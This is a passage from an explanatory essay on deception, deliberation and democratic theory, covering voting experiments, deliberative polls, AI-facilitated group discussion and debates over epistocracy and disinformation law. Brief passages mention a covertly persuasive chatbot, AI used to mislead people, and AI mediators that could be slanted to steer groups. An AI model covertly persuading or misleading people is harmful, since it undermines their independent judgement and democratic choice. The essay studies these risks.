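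*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) scores forecasts as right or wrong and finds an average correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of identical models. At that correlation, ten copies of a model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, or 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68). By the same formula, even a million copies would be equivalent to only about 1.5.

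People who ask the same chatbot can still reach different conclusions, because they ask different questions and sometimes ignore the answers. A popular chatbot could even lower q by correcting deceptions that would otherwise fool nearly everyone. Its effect on elections depends more on how it handles those deceptions than on its average accuracy.

### What discussion can add to voting

Deliberation gives voters a chance to improve their opinions before an election counts them. One way to do this is to pool information. Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, give the example of a group trying to identify an animal. One member knows only that it swims and another only that it flies, but together they can guess that it is a duck.

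Discussion also lets people test each other's reasons. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Mercier and Sperber argued that humans evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' arguments. People scrutinize other people's arguments much more closely than their own. This makes solitary thinkers biased, but when members of a group disagree, each looks for flaws the others have missed.

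People who argue that groups correct individual errors often cite a puzzle with four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Participants must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About one person in ten solves this alone, but in one well-known experiment about three-quarters of small groups did. Once one member explains the answer, the others can check it for themselves, which voters can rarely do with a claim about a foreign war or a secret payment.

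The political theorist Hélène Landemore used a similar idea to defend democracy in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She drew on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page showing that a varied group of problem solvers can beat a group of the best individuals. The best individuals tend to think alike and get stuck at the same point, while someone with a different approach can find a way forward. Landemore argued that including more people usually brings in more ways of thinking.

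The philosopher Brown objects in *Propaganda, Misinformation, and the Epistemic Value of Democracy* that these mechanisms work only if citizens start from mostly true beliefs. A group with many ways of thinking can still go wrong if all its members reason from the same false report. In a June 2003 poll, 48% of Americans wrongly believed that investigators had found clear evidence that Saddam Hussein was working closely with al-Qaeda. Such false beliefs predicted support for the Iraq war better than any other factor in the analysis, though some people may have adopted them because they already supported the war. Brown adds that whether officials were lying or mistaken makes little difference to voters' decisions.

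### Discussion makes people better informed and more alike

Burdea and Woon tested both effects with 250 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Groups of five judged whether statements about political and general facts, and claims by real politicians, were true. Some groups voted without talking, while others could first chat by text for up to three minutes. Members earned a dollar if the majority was right. The table shows the percentage of individual votes and group decisions that were correct, with statements grouped by how well participants judged them beforehand.

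| Statements | Individual votes, no chat | Group decisions, no chat | Individual votes after chat | Group decisions after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77 | 92 | 81 | 83 |
| Medium | 52 | 52 | 57 | 56 |
| Hard | 33 | 22 | 44 | 44 |

Chatting improved individual votes at every level of difficulty, but groups that chatted made worse decisions about easy statements. By Condorcet's arithmetic, if five people are each right 77% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 92% of the time, which matches the result for groups that did not chat. After a chat, members were each right 81% of the time, but their majority was right only 83% of the time because they mostly voted the same way. If they had erred independently, their majority would have been right 95% of the time.

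For the hard statements, where most people started out wrong, voting alone increased the error and discussion reduced it. This is encouraging because a successful deception also leaves most voters wrong. But even after discussion, the groups were right less than half the time. The researchers chose the difficulty categories after seeing participants' answers, so these results need to be replicated.

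Discussion can also make a group's opinions more extreme. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this the law of group polarisation. In a 2005 experiment, he and his colleagues had people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss political issues with others from their own city. The Boulder groups became more liberal and most of the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. When like-minded people talk, most of the new arguments they hear support what they already think, and they also adjust their views to fit in.

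The people who speak most in a group may have the most influence, even if they know the least. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker found in 2012 that women in groups with few other women spoke much less than their share when the group decided by majority vote. A group can therefore miss information that one of its members has. Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knew, so a falsehood that all members have heard may get more discussion than a correction that only one has heard.

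### America in One Room

Some organisers try to prevent these problems by structuring how people discuss the issues. In a Deliberative Poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, studies and discusses the issues, and then answers the survey again. The participants do not have to agree.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, a Deliberative Poll that brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The voters discussed 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13 and questioned experts with opposing views. A comparison group of 844 people answered the surveys but stayed at home. Democrats and Republicans had started far apart on 26 of the proposals. The table shows some of the largest changes.

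| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Create a government savings bond for every newborn | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

Compared with the people who stayed at home, the two parties moved significantly closer together, or ended up on the same side, on 20 of the 26 proposals. Members of each party also rated the other party 13 or 14 points higher on a 100-point scale. Sunstein's theory predicts the opposite only for one-sided discussions, and these groups heard arguments from both sides.

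People can come to agree without becoming more accurate. The participants may have given up mistaken beliefs about refugees, or they may have become more sympathetic after meeting people with immigrant relatives. Both are good reasons to reconsider, but only the first corrects a factual error.

Most of the changes faded within ten months. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) scored people's views from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen to 4.01 by the following July. Across all the issues, the researchers found no clear lasting change compared with the people who had stayed at home. The Fox viewers who watched CNN for a month also returned to their old opinions after they went back to watching Fox.

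The lasting effect on voting intentions appears larger. In October 2020, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points, while the comparison group favoured him by 3.8. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening", since participants also followed the campaign more closely and knew more about who controlled Congress.

But the two groups differed from the start. People in the comparison group were 11 percentage points more likely to have no education beyond high school. Their policy views were also 0.33 points more conservative, a larger gap than the weekend's average effect on participants' overall score (0.27 points). After adjusting for such differences with a statistical model, the researchers still found more support for Biden than they expected among participants with middling views. However, such a model cannot account for unmeasured differences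 between people who will spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers and people who won't.

Citizens' assemblies also use random selection, but they meet for longer and vote on recommendations. British Columbia's assembly had about 160 members and met over successive weekends. It proposed a new voting system, which 58% of voters supported in a 2005 referendum, just short of the required 60%. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in 2018. So assemblies can make proposals that many other voters accept. Most assemblies have no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much the discussions changed members' minds.

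### What keeps deceivers out of the room

Propagandists can fill a public meeting with supporters, but they cannot easily get those supporters into a random sample. If 1,000 of America's roughly 160 million registered voters were secretly working for a foreign government, a random sample of 523 would have about a 1 in 300 chance of including at least one of them. Random selection protects less well in practice, because people can refuse the invitation and those with an agenda may be more eager to accept.

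The organisers of America in One Room also had experts with opposing views check the briefing materials for accuracy and balance. Participants could ask neutral fact-checkers questions, and they gave their final opinions in confidential questionnaires, which reduced the pressure to conform. The organisers told moderators not to reveal their own views, and over 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

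These safeguards keep out much of the propaganda, creating something like the conditions Dewey wanted. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the same people would deliberate while others were trying to deceive them. The safeguards also give deceivers fewer but more valuable targets, because anyone who controlled the briefing materials or the choice of experts could influence every group at once.

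Researchers do not seem to have planted a deliberate deceiver in a Deliberative Poll or a citizens' assembly. Such a test would be useful because even one deceiver can make a small group much less accurate. If five people are each independently right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. Replacing one of them with someone who always votes for the wrong answer lowers this to 65%. If the deceiver also persuades one honest member, the other three must all be right, which happens 34% of the time. A secret ballot limits the deceiver to one vote, while discussion gives him a chance to win more but also lets the others try to expose him.

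The experiments closest to this question test conformity. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch had actors give the same wrong answer about the length of a line, and real participants went along with them about a third of the time. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) describes a modern version, in which one real participant joins a video call with six actors who all give the same scripted answer, whether right or wrong. The actors in both experiments only state answers, while a skilled liar would also give reasons and would usually be in the minority.

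AI agents can influence a group without trying to deceive it. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed AI agents among people trying to agree on how to describe an abstract shape. When a third of the participants were agents, the agents contributed about 61% of the words in the final shared vocabulary. When three-quarters were agents, the group agreed strongly, but on words such as "triangle" instead of "rabbit", which people had seen in the shape. The agents started out similar to one another and changed their wording less than the humans did. A swarm of fake citizens could do the same on purpose, although people may defend a political opinion more firmly than a description of a shape.

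### AI as a facilitator

AI could also help groups deliberate. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the Habermas Machine, a system designed to find common ground. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains the procedure. Each member writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The AI drafts statements meant to express the group's shared view, and the members vote for the one they prefer. They then criticise the winner, and the AI uses their criticisms to write new versions for a final vote.

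In the original British experiments, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and the AI's statements reflected dissenting opinions as well as the majority's. But the system chooses statements by predicting how strongly members will endorse them, without testing whether they are true. If every member believes a false rumour, a statement that includes it may be more popular than one that questions it.

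*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested accuracy directly by asking 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates in an online chat. Each member saw some information that everyone had and some that was private, and what each person could see pointed to a different candidate. The group could identify the best one only by sharing what its members knew. An AI facilitator, which did not know the answer, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and argued for alternatives when the group agreed too quickly.

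All three members chose correctly in 56.5% of groups with the AI, compared with 32.6% of groups without it. When the AI addressed the whole group, members revealed on average 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without it. Groups with the AI were also much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain may have come from greater agreement instead of better judgement. Members had a reason to cooperate, because they earned a bonus only if they all chose the best candidate. If one member had lied about a private fact, the AI's summary might have spread the lie.

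Other trials have found smaller benefits. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems*, found that groups were better than individuals at spotting machine-written paragraphs. Adding a chatbot to support the discussion made members participate more and give more varied reasons, but did not make them substantially more accurate. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three divided money between charities. People liked having an AI facilitator, but it did not significantly improve agreement, and members of groups without one felt just as heard.

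### Who controls the mediator

The organiser of a discussion normally chooses the AI model and writes its instructions, while the company that trained the model shapes how it responds. *Agora* (2026) cites concerns that such systems could misrepresent participants and give too much power to whoever interprets their views. If an AI could write ten statements that a group would find about equally acceptable, a dishonest organiser could, without inventing anything, show members only the three that favour his policy. Because members would vote freely, their approval would make the result look fair.

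Even an unintended bias could matter more in an AI than in a human moderator. America in One Room had about 40 small groups. If each had a different moderator who unintentionally moved opinions five points in a random direction, the errors would mostly cancel and the overall average would typically be off by only 0.8 points. An AI that moved every group five points in the same direction would shift the average by five points.

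The eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot is weak evidence that a slanted mediator would be harmless, because the chatbot rarely got a chance to raise its subject. A mediator can influence the discussion with every message, and members expect it to be neutral. Researchers could measure the danger by secretly giving some groups a slanted mediator and checking whether members noticed and whether their decisions changed, but they do not appear to have done so yet.

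*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) argues that participants should be able to trace how a system used their contributions and to challenge the result. This would help a member who finds that the AI left out her objection, but many people don't want to spend the time. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes to save people that time by having AI representatives deliberate for them. If those representatives were all copies of one model, together they might have little more independent judgement than a single copy. Using models from several companies would help, but less so if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

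## What rival theories of democracy conclude from the evidence

Proposals to let AI representatives deliberate for people assume that citizens will deliberate badly or not at all. Political theorists have older remedies for the same weakness. They disagree about how well voters judge and about what voters are owed, and evidence can settle only the first dispute. Proof that most people vote badly would not show that anyone may take away their votes, just as a man's bad management of his money doesn't give his clever neighbour the right to run his bank account. The table separates each proposal's claims about how well voters judge from its claims about what they are owed.

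| Proposal | What has to be true of people | What people are owed |
|---|---|---|
| Let only those who pass an exam vote (Brennan) | Those who pass choose better | Nobody should have to obey incompetent decisions |
| Leave more to markets or local government (Caplan, Somin) | People choose more carefully when their own choice settles the matter | Majorities may not impose their mistakes on others without limit |
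| Reduce material inequality (Stanley) | Inequality produces false beliefs that propagandists exploit | Citizens should take one another's perspectives into account |
| Give power to citizens chosen by lot (Landemore) | Ordinary people judge well if they have time and hear opposing experts | An equal chance of power is equal enough |
| Keep elections with equal votes | Voters notice bad government, and losers leave office | Knowing more does not entitle anyone to rule |

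### Brennan's exam for voters

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) imagines a jury that ignores the trial and convicts the defendant anyway. He argues that the verdict should not bind even a guilty defendant. Brennan concludes that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force because of an incompetent or morally unreasonable decision. Voters choose the people who use such force, so he thinks they should have to pass an exam on basic social science and the candidates. This would be a moderate epistocracy, a system in which the law gives more power to people who know more. He claims only that it would be less unjust than giving everyone a vote, not that it would be fully just.

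The evidence partly supports his view of voters. In Angelucci and Prat's quizzes, about half of Americans could not confidently tell the month's main news from false stories. But an exam tests knowledge, which doesn't reliably protect people from deception. Education made no clear difference to how well people judged headlines, and moderately well-informed Republicans were more wrong about the deficit under Clinton than the least informed Republicans.

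Ingham and Wiens explain in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* how a voter exam could make an electorate worse even if knowledge improves everyone's vote. People with strong partisan motives are more likely to learn about politics, so an exam may select for partisanship. Similarly, statins lower the risk of heart disease, yet people who take them may have a higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people at risk.

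Restricting the vote to people who pass a political knowledge exam could lead to worse choices even if knowledge improves everyone's judgment. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 voters are partisans, who choose the better candidate 40% of the time without political knowledge, and the other 500 are apathetic, and do so 60% of the time. Knowledge adds ten percentage points for everyone, but 450 partisans have it and only 50 apathetic voters do. The 500 people who pass the exam will choose correctly 52% of the time, compared with 55% for the whole electorate. These numbers are invented, and Ingham and Wiens conclude only that nobody has given a good reason to expect better choices from an electorate that has passed an exam, not that universal suffrage works better.

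Brennan could reply that his jury argument is about how people decide, regardless of the results. But then his exam would have to exclude people who reason badly, and a well-read partisan could easily pass it. *Finding the Epistocrats* argues that there is no way to identify politically competent people.

The philosopher David Estlund objects to epistocracy on moral grounds. He would say to the expert, "You may know better, but who made you boss?" Brennan answers that he isn't making experts into bosses, only refusing to give incompetent people that power. Estlund also argues that power must rest on a basis that all reasonable people could accept, and that reasonable people will never agree on where competence begins. Brennan himself gives the hard case of a woman who knows nothing about the candidates but follows her well-informed sister's advice. Lupia and McCubbins would consider her a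 competent voter even though she would fail the exam.

An exam would also give deceivers something new to manipulate. Until the 1960s, officials in the American South used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting. A president willing to lie about an election result would have a strong reason to influence who writes the questions.

### Markets and moving vans

Caplan would rather have voters decide fewer things than exclude some voters. In his 2006 lead essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, he compares the public's beliefs with economists'. In one survey, 47% of non-economists called "too many immigrants" a major reason the economy was not doing better, while 80% of economists said it was no reason at all. Adjusting for differences such as income and job security narrowed the overall gap between the two groups only slightly. Caplan concludes that voters err in the same direction,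 so their errors don't cancel out. He would leave more decisions to markets, and suggests giving graduates an extra vote or letting a panel of economists strike down laws.

His argument depends on why voters are wrong. Better information won't help much if they prefer comforting beliefs, but it might if they have never heard the other side. The experiment in which Fox viewers were paid to watch CNN supports both explanations, since they learned facts Fox had left out but mostly went back to it when the payments stopped.

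In his reply to Caplan, Estlund points out that voters and consumers are the same people. Caplan thinks they are more careful as consumers because they suffer the consequences of their own mistakes. But a large personal stake doesn't protect people from organised deception. Smokers had their lives at stake, and in 2006 an American federal judge ruled that tobacco companies had deceived them for decades about the dangers of smoking. Estlund adds that people cannot use markets to decide whether to open a border, and that economists have no special knowledge of when a war is worth the deaths it will cause.

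The law professor Ilya Somin, in *Democracy and Political Ignorance*, bases his argument more on voters' ignorance. In a May 2009 poll, 24% of Americans knew that the "cap and trade" bill concerned the environment, while 46% thought it was about health care or Wall Street. Somin thinks democracy works better than the alternatives, but he would limit and decentralise government so that people can "vote with their feet" by moving to places whose policies they prefer. In *Strengthen Democracy by Empowering People* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), he argues that most people probably spend more time researching a television than a candidate, because their choice determines which television they get.

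Someone choosing a city can also visit it, which makes her harder to deceive than a voter judging a foreign war. But moving is expensive, and people can't escape a war or recession that affects the whole country by moving to another city. Somin would make moving cheaper by ending zoning rules that keep housing scarce.

Decentralisation may also give power to the officials whom voters watch least. In Cato Unbound's *The Fox and the Hedgehog* (2013), the legal scholar Heather Gerken contrasts Somin's ideas with those of his then colleague David Schleicher. Schleicher thinks voters know the main difference between the national parties, so they can hold national politicians to account. In state and local elections, however, they mostly vote on how the national parties are doing rather than on, for example, whether the mayor runs the schools well.

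Somin (2023), in *Top-down and bottom-up solutions to the problem of political ignorance*, also thinks that paying voters to learn about politics deserves serious consideration. Payment got Fox viewers to watch CNN and answer quizzes about it correctly. Whoever wrote the questions could bias them, but a citizen who failed a biased quiz would lose only the payment and could still vote.

### Whether a deceived public is worse than an ignorant one

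Somin and Caplan attribute voters' errors mainly to incentives, while Stanley traces many of them to inequality. People who benefit from an unequal society want to believe that they deserve their position, and those who do badly may come to accept the same explanation. Stanley calls such beliefs, including the belief that society rewards merit, flawed ideologies. Propagandists exploit these beliefs and hide the harm they do, so citizens stop taking some fellow citizens' perspectives seriously. Swanson (2016), in *Critical Notice of How Propaganda Works, by Jason Stanley*, summarises Stanley's radical conclusion that legitimate democratic deliberation requires material as well as political equality.

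Stanley says his argument uses no premises about morality or justice, and it does avoid the usual claim that inequality is unfair. But a reader who thinks elections only need to remove bad rulers does not share his ideal of deliberation, so she could accept every step and still see no reason to redistribute wealth.

There is little evidence on his causal claim. In Angelucci and Prat's quizzes, well-paid graduates recognised true news more often than others did, which suggests that inequality affects what people know, but not that it makes them believe propaganda. A better test would be whether the same false message persuades fewer people in more equal societies, or after a society becomes more equal.

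Other critics question how much propaganda matters or how Stanley defines it. Brennan objects in *Propaganda about Propaganda* (2017) that voters would be ignorant and irrational even without propaganda. Leiter and Leiter, in *Not Your Grandfather's Propaganda*, complain that Stanley doesn't use the word in its familiar sense. In his technical sense, the most dangerous propaganda appeals to an ideal while undermining it, as when a politician restricts voting in the name of fair elections. The Leiters point out that much of the American propaganda for invading Iraq consisted of plain falsehoods and misleading statements.

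Brown accepts some of these criticisms but thinks false beliefs endanger democracy wherever they come from. He answers Brennan's point about ignorance by distinguishing it from false belief, using the example of two voters who both care about immigration. Mary knows that she knows little about immigration's effects, so she chooses a candidate using what she does know about climate policy. Paul believes fake news that most immigrants commit crimes, so he votes to close the borders.

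The difference is greater in a large electorate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 voters know which candidate is better and the other 900 choose at random. On average, 550 people vote for the better candidate, because the random votes cancel out. If a lie lowers the 900 voters' chance of choosing correctly to 44%, the better candidate gets only 496 votes on average, which is too few to win.

However, ignorant people often don't realise that they are ignorant. In a survey Brown cites, 74% of people who greatly overestimated how many American families received welfare were confident in their answer, compared with 47% of those who estimated correctly. Ignorance also makes people easier to deceive. In the British debates, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was largest among people who knew little about the issue. An ignorant public as modest as Mary would be safer than one that believes lies, but a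 real ignorant public may soon come to believe them.

Brown also doubts that deliberation can solve the problem. In a 1999 Australian Deliberative Poll, the share of participants who knew how a proposed republic's president could be dismissed rose from 16% to 73%. Brown objects that this shows people learning something new, which is easier than giving up a false belief. Newer evidence weakens his objection, since conversations with an AI have lastingly reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But those experiments used AI to correct false beliefs, and AI can be just as effective when used to mislead people.

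### Choosing lawmakers by lot

In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore responds to doubts about mass elections by proposing assemblies of between 150 and about 1,000 randomly selected citizens, who would be given the time and means to judge well. The assemblies would set agendas and make laws, while other citizens could contribute ideas online and sometimes vote in referendums.

Somin (2016) argues in *Why Political Ignorance Undermines the Wisdom of the Many* that real democracies are very unlikely to meet the conditions that Landemore's earlier defence of democracy required. Selecting an assembly at random partly addresses his objection because it gives members a stronger incentive to learn. In a 501-member assembly, one member has about a 3.6% chance of casting the deciding vote if the others vote as if by coin toss. If the better policy would leave her $5,000 richer, knowing which policy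 is better would be worth about $180 to her, compared with a twentieth of a cent in the earlier example of a national election.

The results from citizens' assemblies and Deliberative Polls are encouraging, but they come mostly from advisory bodies. An assembly that made laws would attract more lobbyists and more people trying to deceive its members. Voters also could not punish those members at the next election, because the members would not be running for office.

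Random selection also raises a question about equality that evidence of how well assemblies perform cannot settle. If 500 Americans served each year, about one registered voter in 5,000 would serve at some point in a 60-year adult life. Everyone would have the same chance of serving, but almost everyone would have to obey laws made by people they had not chosen. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that citizens would be expected to defer blindly to the assembly. Landemore can reply that elections give most people even less chance of making laws, and that open participation would give those not selected some influence.

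### Elections that ask little of voters

Many defenders of elections justify them without claiming that voters choose wisely. Some say that equal votes recognise citizens as equals, none of whom is another's natural superior. Evidence of voters' ignorance cannot refute this argument, because it doesn't depend on what voters know. But Estlund points out that a coin toss also treats everyone equally, so fairness alone cannot explain why people should vote rather than toss a coin. He thinks democracy must also tend to produce good decisions, without requiring anyone to rank citizens by wisdom.

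Others value elections as a way to remove rulers without bloodshed. The philosopher Karl Popper made this the main point of democracy, and a 2007 post on Econlib, an economics site, likewise argues for no more democracy than the power to vote rulers out. The post also rejects rule by experts as little better than unlimited majority rule. This defence of democracy holds even if voters are often deceived about tariffs or health care. Lies about who won threaten it much more, because power changes hands peacefully only if the losers and their supporters accept the count. By this standard, the stolen-election claim was more dangerous than thousands of ordinary false stories.

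Elections might also hold politicians to account even if voters noticed only whether life was getting better or worse. The philosopher Loren Lomasky defends this modest standard in his reply to Caplan. He would consider rule by the wise if someone could guarantee that the rulers were wise and devoted to the public good, but no one can, and in the meantime voters can "throw the rascals out".

Yet even this requires some true beliefs. Somin notes that before the 2010 congressional election, two-thirds of Americans did not realise that the economy had grown over the previous year. Voters also have to know who is responsible. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found that American voters punish the president's party for droughts and floods, although some may be judging the government's response. Partisan filtering makes this harder, since regular Fox viewers heard little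 about a Republican president's failures. In Spain in 2004, by contrast, voters could check the government's account of the Madrid bombings against several independent sources.

### Who would decide what counts as deception

Carl Dolan (2026), in *Disinformation, Democracy and the Myth of the Informed Citizen*, argues that European policy on disinformation rests on a demanding theory of democracy, in which elections are legitimate only if citizens can form their own judgements free from manipulation. If voters have always relied on party loyalty and shortcuts, disinformation may be a familiar defect instead of a new kind of threat. Dolan adds that a disinformation campaign must reach people, hold their attention, persuade them and change enough votes to change an election, and that the evidence that campaigns achieve the later steps is generally weaker. If governments act anyway, each of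 their options gives someone the power to decide who is deceiving the public.

Some governments restrict deceptive speech. In Singapore, a 2019 law lets any government minister order a correction to an online statement. The first order went to an opposition politician who had criticised state investments. France gives the power to judges, who can order the removal of certain false claims in the three months before a national election. In an early case in 2019, two Communist politicians asked a court to remove a tweet in which the interior minister said that protesters had attacked a Paris hospital. The court refused because the claim was exaggerated but not wholly invented. Judges are less likely than ministers to protect the government, but a narrow law can easily miss misleading statements like this one. The Facebook stories that did most to discourage vaccination were not false, and a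 law broad enough to cover them would let officials punish accurate reporting.

**Raising trust in reliable sources** should prevent more mistakes than removing false stories if people mostly err by rejecting true ones, as in the earlier example of a news feed. It helps only if the sources deserve the trust, and whoever funds or certifies them can abuse that role. After Poland's Law and Justice party won power in 2015, it let a government minister appoint the heads of public television and radio. International observers found that public television had served as a campaign tool for the president in the 2020 election.

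Voters can trust speakers who are not on a government's approved list. Brown cites research by Adam Berinsky on false rumours about Barack Obama's health care law. Republicans accepted corrections from other Republicans more readily than from anyone else, probably because those speakers had nothing to gain from correcting the rumours. However, governments cannot produce such speakers on demand.

One proposal is to punish leaders who lie, which voters, courts and journalists can all do. Voters often don't punish them. In experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that fact-checks gave Donald Trump's supporters more accurate beliefs about his claims without changing how they felt about him. Politicians may still fear exposure. In 2012 Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to some of nearly 1,200 American state legislators, warning that fact-checkers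 could damage their reputations. Fact-checkers and reporters later challenged the accuracy of those legislators less often than the others, though they challenged few legislators in any group.

Courts can impose heavier penalties. In 2010 British judges overturned the election of Phil Woolas, a Labour member of parliament who had won by 103 votes after falsely accusing his opponent of courting violent extremists. The law they applied covers only false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct, so voters must judge most political lies themselves. A broader law would require judges to decide what a politician knew about a disputed policy, and a government could use it to prosecute its rivals. Even unsuccessful cases could use up a small party's money during a campaign.

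**Leaving the public to judge** means that no official decides what is deceptive. The headline experiments suggest that people can reject many false claims by themselves, but they do much worse with one-sided facts and with an AI that makes more claims than they can check. Private companies would still decide what most people see. The owner of a social network could promote his own side's claims without banning anyone, and users would have trouble noticing.

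The case for letting people judge information for themselves rests on their right to do so as well as their ability. In 1972 the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that a government may not silence speakers just because listeners might believe something false, since adults are entitled to weigh reasons for themselves. But Somin borrows John Stuart Mill's premise that a vote is power over others, so voters who believe a lie harm people who saw through it. Somin concludes that voters should decide fewer things. Someone who thinks voters are entitled to decide those things could use the same premise to argue for restricting the lies they hear.
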